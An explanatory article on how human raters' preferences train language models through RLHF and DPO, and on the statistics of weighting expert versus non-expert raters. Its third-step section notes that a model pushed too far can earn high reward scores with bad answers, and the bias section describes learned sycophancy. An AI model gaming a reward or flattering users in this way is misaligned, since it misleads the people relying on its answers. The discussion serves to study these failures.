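# Expert and non-expert feedback as training data for language models

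## How raters' judgments become training data

In pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush's name, then drifts to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

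To turn a base model into an assistant, companies have some people write good answers for the model to imitate and others judge the answers it produces. People whose judgments are used in training are called raters. Non-expert raters are crowdworkers, contractors or ordinary users with no special knowledge of the subject. Expert raters are people such as doctors, lawyers and programmers whom companies select for their knowledge, usually based on a degree or a job. Raters' mistakes, values and tastes can pass into the model through their judgments. How this happens depends on the training method, the best known of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

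### From the rater's screen into the model

The standard recipe has three steps and comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). First, contractors wrote demonstrations of the answers they thought the model should give, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

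In the second step, raters compare responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the screen that Anthropic's raters used for its assistant of that year. Raters typed a message, saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. They also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. OpenAI's contractors instead ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Both methods produce preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for one prompt and a label marking the one the rater preferred.

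Suppose a rater asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Response A is long, friendly and neatly laid out, and its answer is yes. Response B is a correct two-sentence answer, warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of some of those tablets. The rater, who knows no pharmacology, picks A. The dataset includes the prompt, both responses and her choice of A, but not her reasons or any record of what she knows about drugs.

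The developers then train a reward model on many thousands of such pairs. A reward model is a language model with a refitted output, so that it produces a single number for any response. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, rests on the assumption that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, gives

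P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between A's score and B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that chance is σ(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by lowering the loss, −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so a surprising label moves the scores more than an expected one.

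The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the gap from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. But several different situations could produce that gap. A may be better, and 27 raters made a mistake. The 27 may want something from an answer that the other 73 do not care about. Or A may be wrong, as in the ibuprofen case, and 73 raters were fooled. The standard formula has no term for who the rater is or how often she is right, and proposals to weight raters by expertise in effect add one.

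The third step involves no raters. The model writes responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates raters' judgments, and a model that strays too far can earn high scores with bad answers. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness scores predicted raters' choices at very nearly the rate the formula implies, but they also found serious failures once training pushed towards much higher scores. This step can also spread a rater's mistake. If the reward model has learned from pairs like the one above to score long, confident reassurance highly, the language model will learn to offer it on questions about other drugs that no rater saw.

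Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model. For each pair, as Lambert explains, DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm of that relative change, multiplied by a constant, replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula. This saves a stage of training and a good deal of computing, but it doesn't correct bad labels, because DPO trains on the same pairs.

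Users of finished products supply feedback too. Some chat applications show two responses and ask users to choose one, while others offer a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under a single response. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response without comparing it to another, so training on it directly requires a different algorithm, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization. Whether companies train on these signals or only use them to evaluate models varies by application, according to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* in the online version of the textbook.

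A newer way to turn expert judgment into training data is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give five points for mentioning the effect on blood pressure and one for clear writing. Another language model checks each response against the list, and the weighted score becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a question with a checkable answer, such as a sum, as a special case in which the rubric has one criterion. Rubrics are attractive because they also work for the many tasks that have no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers training runs in which the reward is based on criteria written by experts. An expert who writes a rubric has to state explicit rules that apply to every response, which she doesn't have to do when she chooses between A and B. Rubrics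 are not always written by experts, however, and in the examples that Lambert prints, a language model writes the criteria.

### Who the raters are, and how companies chose them

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. In a screening test, the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% for each. They also graded the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, looking for an average of 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

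That last question is about claimed expertise, which is expertise that a rater reports, or that a credential implies, before anyone has tested it. The agreement scores measure how closely a rater agrees with OpenAI's researchers. This differs from measured reliability, which is how often a rater's labels match a known answer, or an estimate of that rate made from the labels themselves.

In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic selected raters quite differently. They recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and some others on Upwork. They looked closely at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well, and writing is easier to spot-check than labels. They banned a few workers for very poor data, but did not filter anyone by agreement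 or any other direct measure of label quality.

In a later check of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Both figures somewhat overstate the raters' consistency, since two people flipping coins would agree on half of all pairs. The statistic kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. With chance agreement at 50%, an observed agreement of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26, and 73% gives 0.46. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from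 differences between raters or from noise.

The two figures do not show that screening worked, because one compares raters with researchers and the other compares raters with each other, on different tasks. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues report that these raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Screening may have selected for agreement with the researchers but not for consistency among raters.

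Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. A plausible reason is that the model combines many people's choices, so their independent errors tend to cancel out.

Much less is public about practice in 2026. In a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic writes that it finds crowd workers through data work platforms and has them select preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic also states that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from users' feedback and bug reports. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI employs human raters, called AI trainers. Specialists now form a separate workforce. PYMNTS's *AI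 Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies. One of these platforms, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the trade.

Language models now do some of the judging. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs a dollar or more, and one from a language model less than a cent. He also notes that, as of 2026, no one has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and model feedback in the latest models is not public either, so outsiders can only guess how much of it comes from people, and how much from experts.

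### Three things that go by the name of bias

Critics call raters biased for at least three reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Raters sometimes make shared errors, meaning that they are wrong about a fact in the same direction. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. Adding more raters corrects independent errors but not shared ones. If nine raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If a common misconception leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, while data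 from language models is clean but high in bias. This rule understates the bias in human data on questions where most people share a misconception.

In other cases the complaint is that raters' values differ from those of the people the model will affect. Here there may be no answer key to check against, and a careful, well-informed rater can be as "biased" as a careless one. Ouyang and colleagues are frank about this. They write that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group of contractors, to their own preferences as the authors of the instructions, and indirectly to those of OpenAI's customers, who supplied the prompts. They suggest that for text which mainly affects a minority group, raters from that group should perhaps count for more. The remedy in such cases is to ask different people, or to count them differently. (Their own tests for bias measured something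 narrower, stereotyping, on which InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.)

The third complaint is that raters favor surface features. Lambert lists length, formatting, the opening words of a response, and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with what they already believe. Developers can detect and correct a preference for length or formatting fairly easily. Sycophancy is harder to correct because raters themselves want to hear agreement, and few instructions for raters mention this. Some preferences come from the instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

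In practice the three overlap. Anthropic's researchers tested their reward models on a pair of responses about US presidential elections. One was a plain admission of ignorance, and the other was a polished explanation that got the number of electors wrong. The reward models scored the polished one much higher, so a preference for thorough, fluent answers led to a factual error being rewarded. The rater in the ibuprofen example may have believed response A, or she may just have liked its layout, but the label is the same either way. A pharmacist in her place would probably not have believed it, but pharmacy training doesn't protect against being swayed by layout.

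### What a rater's judgment is for

A company's reason for consulting raters determines whether disagreeing with its researchers counts against the raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to settle a question. Each role calls for a different annotation process.

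| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Match with the designers' own labels; agreement among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | "Is this true, given what you know?" | Agreement among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
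| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

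A low kappa, which means that raters agree little beyond chance, can indicate either mistakes or real differences of opinion. Raters who disagree about a drug dose cannot all be right, but designers should expect disagreement among raters chosen to represent a divided public, and removing the dissenters would defeat the purpose. Even on factual questions, high agreement does not show that raters are right, because they may share the same error. It is better to check their judgments against known answers, where these exist.

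Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, which fits both the screening test and the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 assistant under evidence because its researchers relied on the "wisdom of the crowd". That placement is less secure, since Bai and colleagues say they let raters interpret helpfulness for themselves because the aim was to test training techniques, which sounds more like convenience than a view about what crowdworkers know. Coyne also finds each project inconsistent with its assigned role. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood, a question that makes sense only if raters know something the designers do not. Anthropic, on Coyne's account, weakened its raters' independence by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, although Bai and colleagues describe that channel as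 a place to raise problems and make sure the pay was fair.

Expertise earns a rater extra weight only when she serves as evidence about a fact. A pharmacist is more likely than a passer-by to be right about ibuprofen, so her label carries more information. On whether most people would find a song lyric offensive, she is just one member of the sample. If raters have authority because they represent the public, giving extra votes to people with degrees would undermine that authority. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, the best rater is whoever imitates the designers best, and that may be a layperson who has read the guidelines closely.

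Coyne allows two exceptions, and both support the rule. First, designers may want the model to be accurate, in which case raters who extend their judgment should know the subject. Second, some people may be unusually good at telling what a community thinks, but their expertise is then about a fact, the state of opinion. Even where expertise counts, a degree is only a claim to it. Extra weight is justified if the person is right more often, which somebody has to measure.

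Some questions are hard to sort into roles. Coyne assigns medication doses to evidence about facts, offensive words in popular music to evidence about a community's views, and the choice between an excited and a neutral tone mainly to the designers. The authority role covers whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne grants that the winner is a matter of fact but argues that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. This assignment is the most contestable, since it would let a representative panel vote to keep a model from stating something true.

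The larger difficulty is that raters answer all these questions at once when they choose between two responses. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment for each quality, from different raters. That costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much accuracy should count against tone or offensiveness when the scores are combined. Without the split, a company that gives triple weight to a pharmacist's choice of response B also triples the weight of her preference for short answers.

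## Theory: what weighting raters by expertise does to the learned reward

When some raters are right more often than others, an exact rule gives how much more the accurate raters' votes should count on a factual question with two possible answers. The rule assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that the company collecting the ratings knows how reliable each rater is. Most problems with weighting by expertise arise when one of these assumptions fails.

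### How much an expert's vote is worth

Either response A or response B is correct, and each rater picks the correct one with some probability p, which differs from rater to rater. Before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be correct. If A is correct, the chance of a given set of votes is the product of p for every rater who chose A and 1 − p for every rater who chose B. If B is correct, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that A is correct. Every vote for A multiplies these odds by p/(1 − p), and every vote for B divides them by the same ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best decision comes from a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is

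w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) traces this rule to a 1982 article by Nitzan and Paroush. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, because her vote is evidence for the answer she rejected.

In a panel of one expert who is right 90% of the time and five non-experts who are each right 60% of the time, the expert's weight is 2.20 and each non-expert's is 0.41. The non-experts' weights sum to only 2.03, so the expert always decides the result, and the weighted panel is right 90% of the time, the same as the expert alone. When all five disagree with her, she has only a 54% chance of being right. If all six votes count equally and a coin toss breaks ties, the panel is right 76.9% of the time. A panel made up only of such non-experts would need about 40 members to be right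 90% of the time.

These results hold only if the expert really is right 90% of the time. Suppose the company inferred that figure from her degree, and she is right only 60% of the time, like everyone else. The weighted panel still follows her judgment, so it is right 60% of the time, while equal votes would give 68.3%. Giving her extra weight raises accuracy by 13.1 points if the claim about her expertise is true and lowers it by 8.3 points if it is false, so trusting such claims raises accuracy on average only if more than about 39% of them are true.

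That threshold compares two extreme policies. The company could also count all votes equally and let the expert break ties.

| Rule | Panel's accuracy if the expert is right 90% of the time | Panel's accuracy if she is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, coin toss breaks ties | 76.9% | 68.3% |
| Equal votes, expert breaks ties | 85.5% | 68.3% |
| Log-odds weights based on the claimed 90% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

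Letting a rater who claims expertise break ties does not reduce accuracy if her claim is false, because a tie among equally reliable raters gives no reason to prefer either answer. Fully trusting her is more accurate than this compromise only if such claims are true more than about 65% of the time.

Raters can be tested on questions with known answers instead of being trusted, but a rater who gets three out of three has an observed accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For tests this short, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a cruder weight, the observed accuracy minus one half, which stays finite but cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. Another option is to average over all the reliabilities the rater might have. If every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, three out of three implies an average of 80% and a weight of 1.39, slightly more than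 the combined weight of three of the non-experts above.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Often nobody has an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, which contain errors even when the true values are unavailable for comparison. Their procedure is still in wide use. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips with labels for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, relies on it and sets it out in four steps:

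1. Estimate the correct answer to each question from the raters' labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Work out each rater's error rate against those estimates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The estimated answers are probabilities. If the current weights make A 80% likely, a rater who chose A gets 0.8 of a point on that question, and her reliability is her average score. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each rater has a single reliability and gives one answer per question, step 3 is exactly the log-odds vote. The paper used language models as the voters, and weights from this procedure did about as well as weights from an answer key.

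It may seem surprising that agreement alone can reveal who is reliable. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and for independent raters with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ on a two-option question, this gives

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

An expert who is right 90% of the time agrees with a non-expert who is right 60% of the time on 58% of questions, while two such non-experts agree with each other on only 52%. One expert and two non-experts give three agreement rates, from which we can solve for the three unknown reliabilities and get 90%, 60% and 60%. We can identify the expert because the non-experts agree with her more often than they agree with each other.

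However, the same equations have a second solution, in which the raters are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. The pattern of agreement would be identical if each rater were wrong as often as she is right in the first solution. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes this point formally, and notes that someone has to choose between the solutions, for instance by naming one rater as better than chance. Starting from a majority vote makes the choice by assuming that most raters are better than chance. A credential could also settle it. Without assuming that the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, the company would only need to believe that she is right more than half the time.

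### When most raters share an error

Dawid and Skene's procedure also assumes that raters' responses are independent given the true answer. This assumption, which fails when raters share an error, is harder to do without than the first. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, calls it the key assumption of their model.

Suppose five non-experts and a pharmacist answer 100 questions about drugs. The non-experts are all right on 70 of them, but a popular misconception leads them to the same wrong answer on the other 30. The pharmacist is right on 90% of each kind. A majority vote takes the non-experts' answer on every question, so Step 2 gives each non-expert a reliability of 100%. The pharmacist gets 66%, because she agrees with them on 63 of the 70 easy questions and 3 of the 30 hard ones. Further rounds change nothing. The procedure ranks the pharmacist below the less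 accurate non-experts because she was right about the misconception.

Scoring the raters against an answer key would not fix this panel. The five non-experts are each right 70% of the time, which gives each of them a weight of 0.85. Their combined weight is 4.24 against the pharmacist's 2.20, so the panel follows them and is right 70% of the time, even though the pharmacist is right 90% of the time. Each weight is correct for an individual rater, but adding them wrongly counts five people repeating one misconception as five separate pieces of evidence.

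One way to discount repetition is to estimate how many independent votes a panel is really worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where n is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the drug example φ is 1, so the five non-experts are worth one vote, with a weight of 0.85, and the pharmacist prevails. Kohli applied the formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39 and the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. Dawid and Skene's procedure did slightly worse than a plain majority on that dataset. Simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4 and 5.8 votes, but this probably flatters the humans. Kohli took the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so a misconception common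 to most people would not count as an error at all.

Hiring more raters does not solve the problem. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove this for a yes-or-no task in which every judge is better than chance, but the whole panel sometimes swings to "no" when the answer is "yes". If half the items are "yes" items and the panel swings the wrong way on 20% of them, a rule that assumes the judges are independent ends up with a 10% error rate, however many judges vote. In this setting, a rule that models the dependence can bring the error down to zero, because the judges cluster more tightly on "yes" items, whichever way they swing, and the rule can use this to identify those items. This would not work in the drug example, because the non-experts are unanimous on both kinds of question.

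### From votes to preference pairs

A reward model has to assign scores to responses as well as pick winners. The usual way to bring reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula is to give each rater a number β, called her rationality, which multiplies the gap between the two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)).

A rater with β = 0 chooses between two responses at random, and one with a very large β nearly always picks the response with the higher true reward. Standard RLHF sets β to 1 for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes β as a common way to represent differences in reliability or expertise.

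This is the log-odds rule in another form. Under the formula, a rater's log-odds of picking the better response are β times the gap. When the gap is 1, a rater with β = 2.20 is right 90% of the time and one with β = 0.41 is right 60% of the time, like the expert and the non-experts above. When the gap is smaller, both come closer to guessing, and the expert's vote counts for less.

A developer who wants experts to count for more can raise their β or multiply their loss, which counts each of their labels several times. These have different effects on the learned reward. Suppose 75% of pharmacists prefer B to A, and only pharmacists rate the pair. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward gap is ln 3, or 1.10. Tripling the loss doesn't change the gap, because three copies of every label have the same 75% win rate. Setting β to 3 shrinks it to 0.37, because the formula treats raters with a higher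 β as more careful, and if careful raters still choose A a quarter of the time, it implies that the two responses must be close.

If an equal number of non-experts is added, 75% of whom prefer A, the two groups cancel out under equal weighting and the gap is zero. Tripling the pharmacists' loss produces a gap of 0.51 in favor of B, and larger multipliers bring the gap closer to the 1.10 that pharmacists alone would give. Setting β = 3 for the pharmacists and β = 1 for the non-experts also favors B, but the gap is only 0.21.

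The size of the gap affects what the finished model does. In Liu and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, each response's original probability is scaled in proportion to e^(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. If τ is 0.5, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by 9, while a gap of 0.37 multiplies them by only about 2. Developers can offset an increase in everybody's β by adjusting τ, so raters' β values matter only relative to one another.

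Loss weights are cruder than β, but using β requires the stronger assumption that all raters are trying to judge the same true reward and differ only in how much noise they add. β also can't represent a misconception, such as that of a rater who is usually wrong about ibuprofen and usually right about everything else, because any positive β implies that the rater picks the better response more than half the time.

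### Expertise that depends on the question

A single β per rater is too simple even without misconceptions, because a pharmacist knows more about drugs than about leases. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make β a function of the rater and of the pair she is comparing:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = σ(β_i(A, B) × (r_A − r_B)).

The training algorithm cannot observe these functions. The expertise problem, as they define it, is to choose which raters to ask about which pairs so that the trained system does as well as possible on the true reward. The algorithm must also learn from the answers who is reliable on what.

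Suppose the pharmacist has a β of 3 on drug questions and 0.5 on tenancy law. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1, she picks the better one 95% of the time on drugs and 62% of the time on tenancy law. Training with her average β of 1.75 puts her accuracy at 85% on both, which underweights her judgments about drugs and overweights those about tenancy law.

Because β depends on the pair, some comparisons fall outside everyone's expertise. Suppose a user asks whether his landlord can evict him for growing medical cannabis. One response gets the medicine right and the law wrong, and the other does the reverse. The pharmacist can judge the medicine and a lawyer can judge the law, but neither can say which response is better overall. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call such comparisons inter-domain queries. In their model every rater's β is low on them, so choosing the best available expert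 does not help much. It may be better to have each specialist compare responses that differ only in her own subject.

According to Liu and colleagues, newer models let β vary with the type of prompt, or estimate it from a rater's background. The second approach would use the data to estimate how much weight a pharmacy degree should get. That estimate would still be an average over everyone with the degree, so good pharmacists would raise the weight given to a bad one's ratings.

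### Why a less reliable rater can be more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that even if β measures reliability, the rater with the highest β is not always the best one to ask. A perfectly rational rater always picks the better response, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so her choices reveal only the order of the two responses. A rater who sometimes makes mistakes will make them more often when the responses are close in quality, so the frequency of her mistakes measures the gap between them.

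A rater with β = 1 picks the better response 62% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so a few dozen of her choices would usually be enough to tell the two gaps apart. A rater with β = 10 picks the better response more than 99% of the time for both gaps. Fisher information is a standard measure of how much one label reveals about the gap's size. For a gap of about 1, it is 43 times higher for the first rater than for the second. At that gap, Fisher information is highest when β is about 2.4, which means the rater picks the better response 92% of the time.

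Barnett and colleagues find that a high β is best when it is unclear which response is better, or when the range of possible gaps is very wide, because it quickly establishes which response is better. Lower values become more useful once that is fairly certain and only the size of the gap is in doubt. The researchers tested this with 21 simulated diners, with β values from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. Choosing the most informative diner for each question recovered the true preferences more accurately than always choosing the most rational one, choosing at random, or always choosing one with β = 1. As expected, the best β fell as the questions went on.

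The result shows that replacing every fallible rater with a near-perfect one can discard information about how much better one response is than another, which matters when a model has to weigh a small gain in clarity against a large loss in safety. It doesn't justify hiring careless raters, because the mistakes are informative only because they are random and follow a known formula. In the simulation, the learner was given every diner's β in advance, each β stayed constant across questions, and all the diners had the same underlying preferences, limits that Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. A non-expert who believes a myth about ibuprofen errs just as often when the right answer is far better as when it is slightly better, so her errors can't be used to estimate how much better it is.

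### Raters who want different things

The models so far assume one true reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what happens when raters have different aims and the reward model cannot tell the raters apart. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the standard setup, this includes the rater's identity, income and expertise.

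They prove that a standard reward model then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual one. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average wins.

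Borda counts can depend on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose 60% of raters are non-experts who rank a friendly but wrong response A first, a correct response B second, and C, a vaguer version of B, last. The other 40% are experts who rank B first, C second and A last. If only A and B are in the pool, A wins 60% of comparisons and scores higher. If C is added, A still beats each rival 60% of the time, but B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B now scores higher, although no rater's preferences have changed. Tripling the weight on the experts' loss has the same effect here as counting each expert's vote three times. Experts then have two thirds of the votes, and B scores higher with or without C.

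Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda counts give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the non-experts could restore A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B. Counting a rater's votes three times also triples the influence that rater can misuse in this way.

A deeper limit is that comparisons don't record how strongly a rater prefers a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning it raises average benefit by 3.2 units per user, yet it loses 80% of comparisons. If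 the low-income students gained only 2 units, mentioning it would lower average benefit by 0.4 units, but the comparisons would be the same. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases using only the comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general comparisons do not determine average benefit. Ranking by comparisons does match ranking by average benefit when the hidden differences among raters act like random noise of the same kind on every response, but they don't in the Pell Grant example.

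### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can shift influence from one rater to another, but this doesn't help when all the experts make the same mistake. Suppose five pharmacists learned the same outdated rule, so they all get the same 10% of questions wrong and the rest right. Any weighting of their votes gives the wrong answer on that 10%. Dawid and Skene's procedure would score all five at 100%, since they never disagree. Rozza and colleagues note that a weighted vote can only return an answer that somebody gave. Preference pairs have a similar limit: if both responses repeat the outdated rule, no choice between them can teach the reward model that the rule is wrong. A non-expert who had read the newer research would be right, but weighting by expertise would give her vote less influence. The correction has to come from outside the panel, for example from a clinical trial.

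Disagreements about values, including those that Coyne would leave to raters with authority, have no answer key, so p has no meaning for them. Methods that estimate reliability will produce a number anyway. Suppose raters compare blunt and gentle comments on amateur poems, and 60% always choose the blunt ones while 40% always choose the gentle ones. Dawid and Skene's procedure, starting from a majority vote, rates the first group as 100% reliable and the second as 0%, which scores a minority taste as incompetence. It then counts each vote for a gentle comment as evidence for the blunt one.

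Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that at least makes such conflicts visible, by giving each response a range of scores instead of one number. They tried it on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers pooled the two without marking which was which. They also tried scoring each response by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, one version preferred the harmful response 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Scoring by the low end in effect judges a response by the aim it serves worst. That may work well for dangerous requests but badly for comments on poems. The company has to decide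 when to use it, because the labels record only what people chose.

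## Simulations and crowd datasets that test expertise weighting

Many tests of expertise weighting use simulated raters, because researchers set each rater's reliability and so know it exactly. Some tests give the system the identity of the right rater and measure what it gains by asking that rater. In others, the system has to estimate who is reliable from the labels, and a few of these tests use labels from real crowdworkers.

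### Choosing among raters of known reliability

In 2022, Daniels-Koch and Freedman studied the expertise problem on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a simulated figure walk. Four simulated raters, each reliable in a different range of situations, compared clips of the system's behavior. An RLHF algorithm called PEBBLE trained the system on their choices.

With raters chosen at random, PEBBLE's final reward averaged 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When each pair went to the rater with the highest β for that pair, the averages rose to 756 and 890. Each average covers only five runs. The improvement on the pole task is about 1.7 standard errors because the runs varied widely, so chance could explain some of it. The improvement on the walking task is nearly 7 standard errors.

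The researchers also tried to avoid comparisons outside everyone's expertise by choosing pairs of similar clips. This raised the walking reward to 950 but cut the pole reward to 580, possibly because near-identical clips give the reward model little information. A compromise, which also favored pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, scored 794 on the pole task and 939 on walking.

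All these gains depended on giving the algorithm every rater's β for every pair, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be feasible with real people. Their experiment measures how much it helps to know exactly who is expert, in tasks much simpler than judging text.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also covers when to ask a rater and whether the answer is worth the cost. In its main test, a system recommends AI conferences to a PhD student without knowing which kinds of paper are relevant to her. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random (β = 0), one almost at random (β = 0.01) and one almost perfectly (β = 50). The system keeps a probability for each possible set of relevance scores, simulates what might follow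 from each action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Over 20 versions of the task, this method earned more than methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. That comparison favors this method because the fixed-period methods estimated relevance from the professor with β = 0.01. If the true scores were 8, 5 and 1, as in the paper's example, she would pick the more relevant kind of paper at most 52% of the time. A fairer comparison used the same planning method but sent each question to a random professor. That version typically failed to identify the best conference, which is good evidence that the choice of rater mattered.

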